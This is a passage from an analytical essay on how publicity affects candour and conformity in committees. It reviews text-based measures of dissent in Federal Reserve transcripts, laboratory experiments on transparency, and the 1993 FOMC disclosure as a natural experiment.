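Many topics reveal nothing about a member's views on policy. By convention, for example, each Reserve Bank president reports on conditions in his or her region. To find the relevant topics, Hansen and colleagues ran a regression that predicts Meade's code for a member (−1, 0 or 1) from that member's topic shares. They used a LASSO penalty, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful topics to zero. Because the procedure splits the data at random, they ran it 100 times and kept the topics selected at least 50 times as predictors of dissent in either direction. This left twelve *policy topics* in the economic discussion and ten in the policy discussion, covering about a third of each discussion.

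They then calculated three kinds of measure from each member's shares of the policy topics:

- *Concentration* is the sum of the squared shares. It is higher when a member sticks to fewer topics.
- *Similarity* is how closely a member's shares match the committee's average. They used three formulas for it.
- *Predicted probability of no dissent* comes from the same regression. It is the chance that somebody with these topic shares would agree with Greenspan's proposal.

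Suppose a committee's average shares of talk on inflation, growth and financial risk are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One member talks most about financial risk, and her shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After a disclosure rule comes in, her shares match the committee's. The first similarity formula, *overlap*, multiplies each of her shares by the committee's share for the same topic, takes the square roots and adds them up. Her overlap rises from √0.10 + √0.09 + √0.10, or about 0.93, to 1. The table adds the other two formulas and a member who talks only about inflation.

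| | Before | After | Inflation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's shares | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Concentration | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Overlap (sum of square roots of products) | 0.93 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dot product (sum of products) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Divergence-based similarity | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |

The member's concentration stays at 0.38, so a researcher who looked only at the breadth of her remarks would see no change. Her similarity rises on all three formulas, but this does not show that she has conformed. She may still be worried about the banks but have stopped mentioning them because nobody else does. Inflation may have risen and she may now consider it the bigger problem, or a colleague may have convinced her that the banks are sound. All of these explanations produce the same numbers. The numbers would also be the same if she were talking about inflation to argue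 that everyone else is wrong about it, because the model ignores word order and measures subjects rather than opinions.

Measured similarity also depends on the formula. Two of the formulas score the member who talks only about inflation as less similar to the committee than a member whose mix of topics matches it exactly, but the dot product scores the first member higher because it rises when a member concentrates on the committee's most discussed topic. In the policy discussion, Hansen and colleagues found that similarity rose significantly only on the dot product among inexperienced members relative to experienced ones after 1993. The inexperienced members also concentrated more on particular topics, which may account for part of the apparent convergence.

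Very short remarks give the model too few words to analyse, so when a member's remarks in the policy discussion contained fewer than five usable terms, Hansen and colleagues gave that member Greenspan's topic shares. They had read these remarks and found that nearly all expressed agreement with him. This reasonably describes what those members said, but it gives the same score to members who sincerely agreed and members who kept their doubts to themselves.

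The predicted probability of no dissent comes closest to measuring conformity. It can detect small shifts that a three-way code would miss, and it covers meetings that Meade did not code. But it measures only whether a member talks about the subjects that dissenters tended to discuss. When Hansen and colleagues used hand-coded dissent instead, they found no significant difference in how inexperienced and experienced members responded to publicity, although the estimate had the same sign as the one from the model. Their clearest evidence of conformity therefore depends on the model's predictions being accurate.

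They also built a measure of *influence*. A member scores highly if other members take up topics he or she raised earlier, and higher still if those members are themselves influential. The idea is that colleagues pick up remarks that contain useful information. However, a member who anticipates well what the chairman will want to discuss would also score highly.

### Hidden dissent

More recent work uses language models that account for how words combine in a sentence. Tsang and Yang trained one to predict votes from speech. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares a member's sentences with the chair's, and produces a score from 0 (the member sounds like someone voting yes) to 1 (like someone voting no). They call a high score *hidden dissent* when the member voted yes. In May 1998, for instance, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Reserve Bank raised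 concerns about inflation and proposed tighter policy, then voted to leave interest rates unchanged.

The model predicted 84.2% of votes correctly in transcripts not used to train it. About 93% of the votes were yes, so a program that always predicted yes would be more accurate but would never identify a dissent. Accuracy is therefore a poor test here. The model's scores also can't be read as literal probabilities, because Tsang and Yang trained it on equal numbers of yes and no votes. If it were perfectly calibrated to that balanced sample, a score of 0.5 would mean about a 7% chance of an actual no vote, and a score of 0.8 about 23%.

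Better support for the measure comes from how it relates to other evidence. Hidden dissent is higher when members' own projections of the appropriate interest rate are further apart, and this spread accounts for about 12% of its variation between meetings. Hidden dissent also rises when inflation is high or unemployment is low, while formal dissent shows no clear relation to either. Differences in members' economic forecasts explain almost nothing after controlling for their policy differences. The paper's introduction gives the two kinds of disagreement roughly equal weight, which is hard to reconcile with these regressions. The results suggest that the model detects real differences over policy, though the scores do not show which way a member leans. Jerry Jordan of the Cleveland Reserve Bank scored 0.82 when he dissented for easier policy in 1992 and 0.80 when he dissented for tighter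 policy in 1994.

"Hidden dissent" can be a misleading name because, as Ortiz and Rodrigo point out, the dissent is hidden from the vote but the public can read about it in the minutes. The model can only score what members say, so measured hidden dissent would fall whether publicity led members to keep their doubts to themselves or they had come to agree. Ortiz and Rodrigo report that recorded disagreement halved after the 1993 reform, which is consistent with either explanation.

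Tsang and Yang also trained a version that estimates hidden dissent from the minutes, which avoids the five-year wait for transcripts. Its scores correlate closely with the transcript-based scores (0.85), but Ortiz and Rodrigo found that, of the two, only the minutes-based scores improved forecasts of economic growth. Staff write the minutes, so those scores partly reflect what the drafters considered worth recording. Ortiz and Rodrigo also built a different measure of disagreement from expressions such as "a few" and "most" participants in the same minutes, but it did not improve the forecasts.

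### Beliefs recorded in advance

A more direct approach is to find out what people believe before they talk. Four times a year, FOMC participants submit economic projections before the meeting. If the projections are far apart but the discussion is harmonious, someone may be holding back. But participants know that the committee will publish their projections, though without names. Ortiz and Rodrigo also cite the view that such projections don't fully capture what a policymaker thinks.

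Researchers can also compare private votes with official decisions. Meade cites a 2001 study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s by Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth. The dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their official decisions. Some justices may have hidden their disagreement for the sake of unity, while others may have changed their minds before the official decision.

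Asking experts for their views in private both before and after a meeting would help researchers tell whether they misstated their views or changed their minds. Suppose a reviewer privately gives a design a 60% chance of being safe, then tells the panel the chance is 90%. If her private answer after the meeting is still 60%, she misstated her view. If it is now 90%, she had probably changed her mind. However, writing down an estimate beforehand might make her more inclined to defend it, which would change the discussion the researcher wants to study.

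In a laboratory, experimenters can give each participant a private clue of known reliability, so they know exactly what information each person has. They assign at random whether outsiders will see what each participant reports. Hansen and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Fehrler and Hughes, as evidence of conformity.

Even then, experimenters have to decide what a candid answer would be. The conforming reviewer in the earlier example stated her belief accurately but concealed her evidence. Experimenters who ask only for a verdict would miss this, so they need to let participants report their clue or their degree of confidence. Experimenters also give participants ready-made clues, whereas Greenspan worried about ideas that members had not finished working out.

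### Self-report

Researchers sometimes have to ask speakers what they left out, because only the speakers know. Interviews and memoirs can also reveal conversations that no transcript covers. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, wrote in 2004 that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. In a passage that Hansen and colleagues quote, Meyer also admitted that when he seemed to be addressing the current decision, he was often "positioning myself, and my peers, for the next meeting". Wrightson, a financial commentary site, reproduces a 1998 remark in which he called it "quite common" for members to differ and still vote unanimously.

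Self-reports are weak evidence about how much publicity matters. Officials who dislike a disclosure rule have a reason to exaggerate its harm, and those who have worked under only one rule have nothing to compare it with. People may also find it easier to report timidity in others than in themselves. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, said that a young, career-oriented president with a family to feed tends to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors". It is unclear whether Roos would have said the same of himself.

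### Which measures detect which outcomes

The table below shows how the measures relate to the four outcomes from the opening section. To tell withholding from displacement, a researcher needs to know both what members believed and what they said outside the meeting.

| Measure | Withholding | Misstating | Preparing | Displacement | Can it tell withholding from displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
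| Votes and voiced dissent | Looks like agreement | A vote that contradicts earlier speech is a hint | Not detected | Looks like agreement | No |
| Counts of words and turns | Possible cause of fewer turns or questions | Not detected | More numbers, longer turns | Possible cause of fewer turns or questions | No |
| Topic measures | Possible cause of narrower or more similar speech | Not detected reliably | More data, sometimes more topics | Possible cause of narrower or more similar speech | No |
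| Hidden-dissent scores | Looks like agreement | Looks like agreement if convincing | Not detected | Looks like agreement | No |
| Beliefs recorded in advance | Detected if the belief never comes up | Detected, if a later private answer rules out persuasion | Only by comparing accuracy | Not detected without records of other conversations | Not alone |
| Laboratory clues | Detected | Detected | Only if participants can work for better clues | Detected if experimenters record every channel | Yes, if they record every channel |
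| Self-report | Detected if people admit it | Detected if people admit it | Detected, but easy to exaggerate | Detected if people admit it | Yes, if people answer honestly about both |

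## Experiments that assign publicity at random

Randomly assigning who speaks in front of an audience lets experimenters separate the effect of publicity from the other changes that usually accompany a reform. However, most participants are students, and the tasks are often artificial, such as making decisions about coloured balls.

### Committees in front of an observer

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, compared three levels of publicity in an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, a computer chose a blue or a red jar with equal probability, and two "voters" had to decide which it was. A quarter of voters received a ball that always matched the jar's colour, while the other voters' balls matched only 55% of the time. Voters knew how reliable their own ball was. They sent each other a first message naming a colour, chatted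 freely for 90 seconds, and then voted. The pair chose red only if both voted for it.

A third student, the observer, then learned the jar's colour and estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. The voters' pay depended only on this estimate. Under *secrecy*, the observer saw only the pair's decision. Under *mild transparency*, she also saw the individual votes, and under *full transparency* she could read the messages and the chat too.

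| | Secrecy | Mild transparency | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who said how well informed they were | 91.5% | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| Lies among claims to be well informed | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |
| Well-informed voters who named the wrong colour in the first message | 0% | 19.2% | 1.4% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | 28.3% (5.5) | 15.5% (1.2) | 15.8% (1.0) |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was red | 25.8% (1.8) | 46.1% (3.6) | 50.7% (6.4) |
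| Wrong decisions overall | 27.0% (3.1) | 30.8% (1.8) | 33.3% (3.5) |

(Standard errors, in percentage points, are in brackets.)

Under full transparency, voters mostly kept sharing their evidence but often overstated its quality. About four in five poorly informed voters still reported the colour of their ball truthfully, but only 13% admitted to being poorly informed. About half of all claims to be well informed were false. Voters were still more honest than the model predicted. Three-quarters of them were poorly informed, so 75% of the claims would have been false if the claims had carried no information.

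Full transparency also changed how people voted. When a poorly informed voter had a blue ball and a partner with a red one claimed to be well informed, the voter always deferred to the partner under secrecy, but did so only 47% of the time under full transparency. Voters had some reason to be sceptical, since half of such claims were lies. But assuming partners were honest about colours, the partner's ball was right with probability 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.77, against 0.55 for the voter's own. When the two disagreed, the partner's ball was therefore right about 73% of the time, so many voters were backing a colour that they had good reason to think was wrong.

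Fehrler and Hughes explain this by arguing that a well-informed voter never needs to change her mind, so anyone who names one colour in the first message and votes for the other shows that she is poorly informed. The observers did mark such voters down, but the penalty was not large.

Under mild transparency, error rates were close to those under full transparency. The model had predicted that voters would share everything and make the same decisions as under secrecy, because nobody outside could hear the discussion. But nearly a fifth of well-informed voters misled their partners about the colour of their ball. Observers judged each voter by her own vote and ignored the pair's decision, so a well-informed voter lost nothing if her partner got it wrong. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that some were trying to stand out from less informed colleagues. A committee that deliberates in private but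 publishes named votes may therefore still be less candid than one that publishes only its decision.

The damage is clearest in pairs where one voter knew for certain that the jar was red and the other held a blue ball. These pairs were never wrong under secrecy, but they were wrong 23% of the time under mild transparency and 45% under full transparency.

The evidence that publicity made decisions worse overall is weaker. The error rate was 6.3 percentage points higher under full transparency than under secrecy, but combining the two standard errors gives a standard error of about 4.7 points for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment had only 14 independent groups of students, which limits its precision. The evidence that publicity changed the *kind* of mistake is much stronger (p < 0.001 for red jars and p = 0.024 for blue ones). Voters who stick to their own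 colour seldom agree on red when red needs both votes, so publicity made pairs miss red jars more often and wrongly choose red less often. Someone who mainly feared a wrong choice of red might have preferred the public committee, even though its members were much less candid.

### Members who favour one side

Unlike the Zurich voters, who did not care whether the jar was red or blue, the committee members in Mattozzi and Nakaguma's *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees* (2023) differ in bias as well as competence, and they may abstain. In the model, public voting reduces the influence of bias on competent members, while secret voting reduces it on incompetent ones. As a result, public voting leads to better decisions when the biases are large, and secret voting does better otherwise. Mattozzi and Nakaguma report laboratory results consistent with these predictions.

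A possible explanation is that competent members know the right answer, so an audience gives them a reason to vote for it even when they would prefer another. Incompetent members, who don't know the right answer, might do best to abstain and leave the decision to others, but abstaining in public could look like an admission of ignorance. If so, public voting makes competent members' votes more informative and incompetent members' votes less informative. The result also supports the earlier argument that publicity can help by leading biased members to hide their preferences.

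### What committees tell outsiders

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested Visser and Swank's prediction that committees argue honestly in private and then present a united front. They recruited 282 students in Rotterdam. Half formed two-member committees that had to adopt or reject a risky project, and the other half estimated how likely each member was to be competent.

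As in Visser and Swank's model, members did not know how able they were, but conflicting signals meant that at least one was not able. The evaluators never found out whether the project was good. Adopting it led to a gain or loss of a little over 100 points, with a small loss on average, so a committee with conflicting signals should have rejected it.

Renes and Visser varied whether the evaluators' estimates were added to the members' pay, and whether each member could tell the evaluators how confident she was in the decision, on a five-point scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". The committee's discussion was private in every session, so the experiment shows what happens when members care about an audience that hears only their conclusions.

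Members misreported their signals to each other in less than 1% of cases in every treatment. But they were much less forthcoming with outsiders when their reputation affected their pay. They then said they were very confident 71% of the time, compared with 28% when reputation did not affect pay, and expressed doubt 3% of the time, compared with 8%.

To find out how much the evaluators could learn, Renes and Visser used a measure called *mutual information*. It starts from the uncertainty, or entropy, about whether a member is able:

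H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that she is able, which was 2/3 in the experiment, giving an uncertainty of about 0.92 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces this uncertainty. Knowing whether the two signals conflicted would have reduced it by about 0.09 bits. The committee's decision and statements together conveyed nearly all of this (0.091 bits) when reputation did not affect pay, but about 40% less (0.054 bits) when it did.

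The evaluators partly allowed for the exaggeration. When reputation did not affect pay, they rated a member who claimed to be very confident about 33 points higher than one who expressed doubt. The gap was about 22 points when reputation did affect pay. This suggests that outsiders can partly discount a united front but cannot find out what doubts it conceals.

Committees with conflicting signals adopted the project about equally often whether or not they cared about their reputation. The model predicted that they would adopt it about a third of the time if they cared and never if they did not. Some participants may have liked taking risks, since those who described themselves as more tolerant of risk were more likely to vote for adoption. An earlier version of the paper, Renes and Visser's *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, reported that decisions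 were more distorted when members could not send statements. The published version, which adds a treatment run in 2023, finds no effect of statements on decisions.

### Individuals and the views of their audience

Other experiments leave out the committee and measure how one person's answers change when others may see them. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara to rate from 0 to 10 their agreement with statements on sensitive topics, such as the removal of Confederate statues. He promised anonymity to one randomly chosen group and hinted to the other that fellow participants might see their answers and names.

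The public group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to what students considered socially acceptable on campus. The shift was larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals, so the gap in opinion between the two sides was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

A shift of this kind need not mislead anyone. If everyone added two points to their true answer, a reader who knew this could subtract them. But if one student's true answer is 3 and another's is 7, and both say 7 in public, the reader cannot tell them apart. Braghieri therefore tested how well the answers predicted other facts about the students, including their behaviour when money was at stake. In one test, described in his pre-analysis plan, he asked participants how much of $100 they would share with Athlete Ally, a group that supports LGBTQ athletes. They decided before learning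 whether their survey answers would be anonymous, so the treatment could not affect the decision.

In the 2021 version, public answers carried 25% to 50% less information than private ones on this kind of test. Orlando gives a range of 30% to 50% in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary of the published article for Bocconi University, and says that the study also covered the San Diego campus. Other students did not fully correct for the distortion. In the 2021 version, they predicted the average shift fairly well, but most did not realise that the shift depended mainly on political ideology, so they read too much into a speaker's public agreement with certain statements.

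These students knew which answers their audience would like. An audience that dislikes lying can have the opposite effect. In *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, Bašić and Quercia (2022) asked participants to report a die roll, which they could gain by exaggerating. Participants reported lower numbers when others observed them. This suggests that publicity can discourage self-serving lies, which is part of the traditional case for it. The result tells us less about whether people voice doubts in public, because someone who keeps a doubt to herself has not said anything an audience could call a lie.

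Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many psychological experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical study, participants form a judgement after hearing that they will have to justify it to someone. If they know that person's view, they tend to move towards it, which saves them from thinking hard. If they do not know it, they tend to consider more sides of the question and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. They are most likely to do this when the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions.

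People who learn before forming a view that they will have to justify it also tend to think more critically, while those who learn this after committing themselves are more likely to look for arguments for what they have already said. Similarly, Renes and Visser mention a 2017 experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which consistent choices improved people's reputations, but the wish to be consistent could make their decisions worse. The Zurich voters who refused to abandon their first message faced a similar problem.

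People in exploratory discussion have not yet committed themselves, so an audience with unknown views might make them more careful, especially if the record ties them to their first guesses. An experiment by Meloso and colleagues (2023), which Renes and Visser also summarise, supports the earlier prediction that conformity weakens when a question is open. Individual forecasters who wanted to look well informed reported their information more truthfully when the question was more uncertain.

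Even when an audience makes people think harder, their judgement does not always improve. Lerner and Tetlock describe cases where people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had been told. A better-prepared speaker may therefore cite more evidence without weighing it better.

### How far students can stand in for experts

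The laboratory results on committees depend heavily on how the experimenters paid people. In Zurich, voters earned nothing for a correct decision, whereas most experts presumably care about getting the answer right. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the pair's decision and had to give both members the same rating, which gave them a shared incentive. Part of the gain from secrecy may therefore come from that incentive rather than from hiding the discussion. Members of a real panel can have shared incentives in public too, if they want the project to succeed.

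However, losing money in an experiment is a weak substitute for damaging a career. A voter who gave way to a partner who claimed to be well informed lost only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average. The computer also drew a new "ability" for each voter every round, so nobody had to feel embarrassed about being poorly informed. An engineer who admits that she doesn't understand a colleague's analysis has more to lose. Even so, participants became less candid with experience. The share who admitted to being poorly informed under full transparency fell from 12.9% in the first ten rounds to 6.8% in the last ten, so longer experiments might find larger effects.

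Long working relationships could also protect candour. Fehrler and Hughes reshuffled the groups every round so that participants could not return favours or punish one another. A well-informed voter could therefore mislead her partner without retaliation, which would be riskier on a standing committee whose members meet for years. In Rotterdam, where committees stayed together for the whole session, members hardly ever misled each other. They also had much less reason to, so the comparison does not prove that familiarity made them honest.

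The greatest limitation of the Zurich and Rotterdam experiments may be that participants could not make their signals more accurate by working harder, so the experiments could detect a loss of candour but not the discipline effect. According to Renes and Visser, a 2021 experiment by Fehrler and Janas on consulting experts found that they gathered more information when a decision maker consulted them individually, but pooled it better when they decided as a group. Making individual contributions visible may similarly encourage effort while discouraging people from sharing what they find. An experiment on publicity would need to allow for both effects to show which is larger.

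### Delegates in Vietnam

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), by Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran, describes a rare field experiment on working politicians. Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly can question government ministers in televised sessions. The researchers worked with an online newspaper to create profile pages for randomly chosen delegates, reporting what each had said and how active each had been. This made behaviour that was already public much easier to find and compare.

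On average, the profiles had no detectable effect on how the delegates performed. But in provinces where more people were online, delegates with profiles took less part in the questioning than similar delegates without them. Delegates exposed to the most publicity were also less likely to be re-elected, so they faced a real threat to their careers, which a laboratory experiment cannot impose.

The lack of an average effect is important because it comes from the simplest comparison in the experiment. The researchers assigned the profiles at random, but they could not assign internet access. Provinces with more internet users also tend to be richer and more urban, and their delegates may differ in other ways. The study gives good evidence that publicity had a worse effect in these provinces, but it cannot establish that internet access was the reason. It also cannot show whether delegates who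 asked fewer questions kept their concerns to themselves or raised them privately with a minister.

The political setting limits how far the result applies to democracies. Vietnam's ruling party controls who may stand for election, so a delegate who embarrasses a minister risks displeasing the people who decide whether she can run again. Voters have little power to reward her. In a country with competitive elections, the same profile might encourage delegates to ask more questions. For an expert panel, the effect of publicity may depend less on whether the country is democratic than on who decides reappointments and whether they want to hear criticism.

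## The Federal Reserve before and after its transcripts became public

In October 1993 most members of the FOMC learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings and that outsiders might read them. Economists treat this as a *natural experiment*, meaning a change that the people affected did not choose, which lets researchers compare their behaviour before and after it. Unlike the students in Zurich and Rotterdam, the members were officials making real decisions. But there was only one committee and one change, so anything else that happened at about the same time could also explain the results.

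### What changed and what did not

Since the mid-1970s, staff had kept the typed transcripts they used to write the minutes. According to Hansen and colleagues, the files became known because Henry B. Gonzalez, a member of Congress, was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The House Banking Committee held two hearings that October. Most FOMC members learned of the files in a conference call on 15 October, as they prepared for the second hearing. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay.

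Sources differ on when the committee decided to publish future transcripts too. Iaryczower and colleagues date the decision to February 1994, while Hansen and colleagues say it became formal in February 1995 but had seemed very likely from the start. Both treat the November 1993 meeting as the first under the new regime. Four members had found out about the files earlier. If they were already being careful, a before-and-after comparison would understate the effect. Hansen and colleagues found that most of their estimates grew when they excluded these four.

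The meetings stayed closed to journalists and the public, and outsiders could not read a remark until at least five years after the meeting. The episode therefore tests the effect of delayed disclosure and provides little evidence about live attendance. Because of the delay, members were also unlikely to worry about how markets would react to their words, so Hansen and colleagues expect any effect to come mainly through career concerns.

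The minutes already gave each member's vote by name, so the earlier regime wasn't fully secret either. In the terms of the Zurich experiment, the FOMC moved from mild to full transparency, though the transcripts were published after a long delay. In Zurich, that step reduced honesty much more than accuracy.

### Less open disagreement

Meade and Stasavage were the first to use the episode. They modelled how making deliberations public changes the incentives of committee members with career concerns to voice dissent. They then tested the model on Meade's hand-coded record of what members said at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, all chaired by Greenspan. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with his proposals after 1993. In the 2004 version of the paper, Meade and Stasavage report this for both the interest rate and the "bias" on future changes.

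Iaryczower and colleagues looked for the same effect over a much longer period, from 1970 to 2008. They counted members as disagreeing if their recommended rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. After 1993, their rate of disagreement was about 10 percentage points lower, after adjusting for staff forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. Among the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, it was only 2 to 4 points lower.

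The longer period makes the estimate more precise but adds years that were very different. Under Paul Volcker, who chaired the committee from 1979 to 1987, the highest and lowest rates that members recommended at a meeting were on average 1.72 percentage points apart. Under Greenspan the gap was 0.21 points. Members choosing among rates so close together will seldom differ from the chair by a quarter of a point, however candid they are, and controls for economic forecasts may not fully account for this. Meade and Stasavage avoid the problem by studying only Greenspan's tenure. However, their earlier years included a recession and their later years did not, so members may also have had less to disagree about later.

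Comparing governors with presidents at the same meetings removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Disagreement fell by about 6 points more among governors than among presidents. This is better evidence that the new regime mattered, but it doesn't show how much either group changed.

The presidents also began to respond to an audience in their own districts. Iaryczower and colleagues found no clear link before 1993 between unemployment in a president's district and how far that president disagreed with the chair. Afterwards, presidents whose districts had unemployment above the national rate recommended lower interest rates. As the gap between district and national unemployment goes from its lowest observed value to its highest, the typical president's predicted recommendation moves from 0.14 points above the adopted rate to 0.14 points below it, and the predicted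 chance of disagreement falls from 29% to zero. Presidents answer to boards of directors in their districts, and may have wanted those boards to see them taking local conditions seriously. They usually favoured higher rates than the chair did, so local pressure for lower rates could bring them closer to his position. Some of the new agreement may therefore have come from this pressure rather than from deference to the chair.

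### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues studied how members talked as well as whether they agreed. Their main sample covers four years on either side of the change and follows the 19 members who were serving when it happened, so that new appointments could not drive the results. For each measure of speech, they estimated

y(i, t) = α(i) + γ · D(t) + λ · X(t) + error

where y(i, t) is the measure for member i at meeting t, α(i) is that member's usual level, and D(t) is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. X(t) allows for recessions, uncertainty about economic policy, two-day meetings and the number of members with doctorates. The coefficient γ is the average change, which the table gives as a percentage of the earlier average.

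| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9%* |
| Statements | −10.0% | −15.7%* |
| Questions | −2.5% | −29.4%* |
| Numbers cited | +53.2%* | +44.6%* |
| Predicted probability of no dissent | Not measured | −1.3% |

(An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.)

In the policy discussion, the average member went from making about six statements per meeting to about five, but each was roughly 50% longer. Questions per member fell from about 1.4 to 1.0 per meeting, a drop of eight for the whole committee. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the meetings became more scripted and more technical, with less back-and-forth. They note that Woolley and Gardner (2017) similarly found fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript over the same years.

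Greenspan had predicted roughly this, but it is not the same as a loss of candour. Members said more, and the predicted probability that a member would not dissent hardly moved. They also do not seem to have reasoned less, since a count of words that signal premises and conclusions shows no independent effect of the change. The drop in questions is more worrying, because members can use questions to raise doubts.

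The light editing of later transcripts could have reduced the counts of statements and questions. It probably does not explain the whole drop in questions, because that drop appears almost entirely in the policy discussion, and editors had no obvious reason to treat the two discussions differently. The rise in the use of numbers could have a cause other than publication. Hansen and colleagues point out that a 1993 paper on monetary policy by the economist John Taylor may have made discussions in all central banks narrower and more technical.

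In a 2015 working paper, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?*, Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg compared the language of the transcripts with that of the published summaries, which staff had always written for outsiders. The two became much more alike after the reform, and the researchers attribute most of this to changes in what members said rather than in how staff summarised it. A handful of words account for nearly all of the shift. Members used "growth", "market" and "inflation" more often, and "think" far less.

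The decline of "think" may be the most direct sign that members became less willing to sound tentative. But it could simply reflect their reading from scripts, since people write "I think" less often than they say it. Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg believe that meaning changed as well as wording, because the shift remained after they accounted for words with similar definitions. They rule out a change in transcription on historical grounds, but light editing might still have removed a few uses of "I think".

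Hansen and colleagues stress a weakness that all these comparisons share. The committee's topics change with the economy, so a before-and-after comparison attributes to publicity any change that the control variables miss. They make this criticism of earlier work on the transcripts in general, including a 2015 paper by Acosta that used latent semantic indexing, a technique that compresses word counts into a small number of dimensions.

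### Newcomers and veterans

To get round this problem, Hansen and colleagues used the prediction that career concerns are strongest among people whose reputations are still unsettled. They measured experience as the number of years a member had worked anywhere in the Federal Reserve system, and estimated

y(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + η · E(i, t) + φ · D(t) · E(i, t) + error

Here E(i, t) is experience and δ(t) is a separate effect for each meeting, which absorbs anything that affected all members alike, such as a recession or a new fashion in economics. The coefficient φ measures how the effect of experience changed once members knew about the transcripts. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, also accounts for light editing of the transcripts, unless the editors treated newcomers' remarks differently from veterans'.

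The paper reports the results as *rookie effects*, meaning the change in a newcomer's behaviour relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before 1993. In the policy discussion, for instance, φ for statements is 0.082, so newcomers cut about 1.6 more statements (20 × 0.082) than veterans did.

Hansen and colleagues tested whether newcomers and veterans were already diverging before the change by repeating the analysis on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990. If the method works, this *placebo test* should find no effect.

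| Measure | Discussion | Rookie effect, actual change | Rookie effect, pretend change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Economic | +48.1%* | +47.5% |
| Share of talk on data topics | Economic | +24.3%* | −17.5% |
| Statements | Policy | −33.7%* | −18.7% |
| Questions | Policy | −52.1%* | −24.3% |
| Numbers cited | Policy | +77.8%* | −27.4% |
| Concentration on a few policy topics | Policy | +8.9%* | −4.0% |
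| Predicted probability of no dissent | Policy | +3.5%* | −0.1% |

Newcomers reacted differently in the two discussions. In the economic discussion, for which members prepare, they cited more data and their choice of topics became less like their colleagues'. In the policy discussion, they spoke and asked questions less often, kept to fewer topics, and sounded less like members about to dissent. Hansen and colleagues read the first pattern as the discipline effect and the second as the *conformity effect*, in which publicity leads members to say what the chair, the majority or the audience expects. Greenspan said little in the economic discussion but opened the policy discussion with his own view, so the contrast fits the prediction that people conform once they have heard a likely answer.

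The placebo results are mostly reassuring. None of the pretend effects in the table is statistically significant, but the one for numbers in the economic discussion is almost as large as the real effect. Hansen and colleagues regard it as noise, and it may be, but newcomers might also have been citing relatively more numbers before anyone knew about the transcripts. The pretend effects for statements and questions are in the same direction as the real ones and about half the size. The results for data topics and predicted dissent are more convincing, because nothing similar appears in the earlier period.

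The percentages also seem too large. The paper reports an average of 6.31 statements before the change, and 1.6 is about 26% of that, not 33.7%. If the percentages for the other rookie effects were calculated from the same baselines as the average changes, they would be about 37% for questions and 39% for numbers in the policy discussion. The direction and significance of the results don't depend on these percentages.

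Conformity is the least secure of these findings. The comparison by experience shows it only in the dissent predicted by the topic model, and the before-and-after comparison shows it only in Meade's hand-coded dissent. With 70 topics instead of 40, the rookie effect on predicted dissent is about the same size but no longer significant.

The rookie effect of +3.5% measures how newcomers changed relative to veterans, so it doesn't show whether the committee as a whole conformed more. The average predicted probability of no dissent did not rise. Newcomers may have become a little more cautious while veterans became a little bolder.

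### Influence and information

If newcomers prepared more but challenged less, their colleagues might have ended up learning either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues try to settle this with their measure of influence, which they define as

influence(i) = Σ w(i, j) · influence(j), summed over all members j

where w(i, j) is how closely the topics that member i raised match the topics that member j discussed later. They scale these weights so that the weights for each listener j add up to 1. They compare the economic discussion with the policy discussion at the same meeting, and the policy discussion with the one at the next meeting.

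Newcomers' influence on the committee rose relative to veterans' after 1993, by 1.8% to 6.7% within meetings and 0.8% to 5.5% across meetings, depending on the formula used to measure similarity. Their influence on Greenspan across meetings rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as important as the conformity effect, because newcomers' remarks had apparently become more informative on balance.

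This does not follow, because conforming can raise the score. In the earlier example, a member changed her mix of topics to match the committee's, and the dot product of the two rose from 0.29 to 0.38. If the committee divides its time the same way at the next meeting, she will match her colleagues' topics there about 31% better than before, even though none of them has learned anything from her. The dot product is the only formula that shows newcomers becoming significantly more similar to the committee in the policy discussion, and it also gives the largest increases in influence across meetings.

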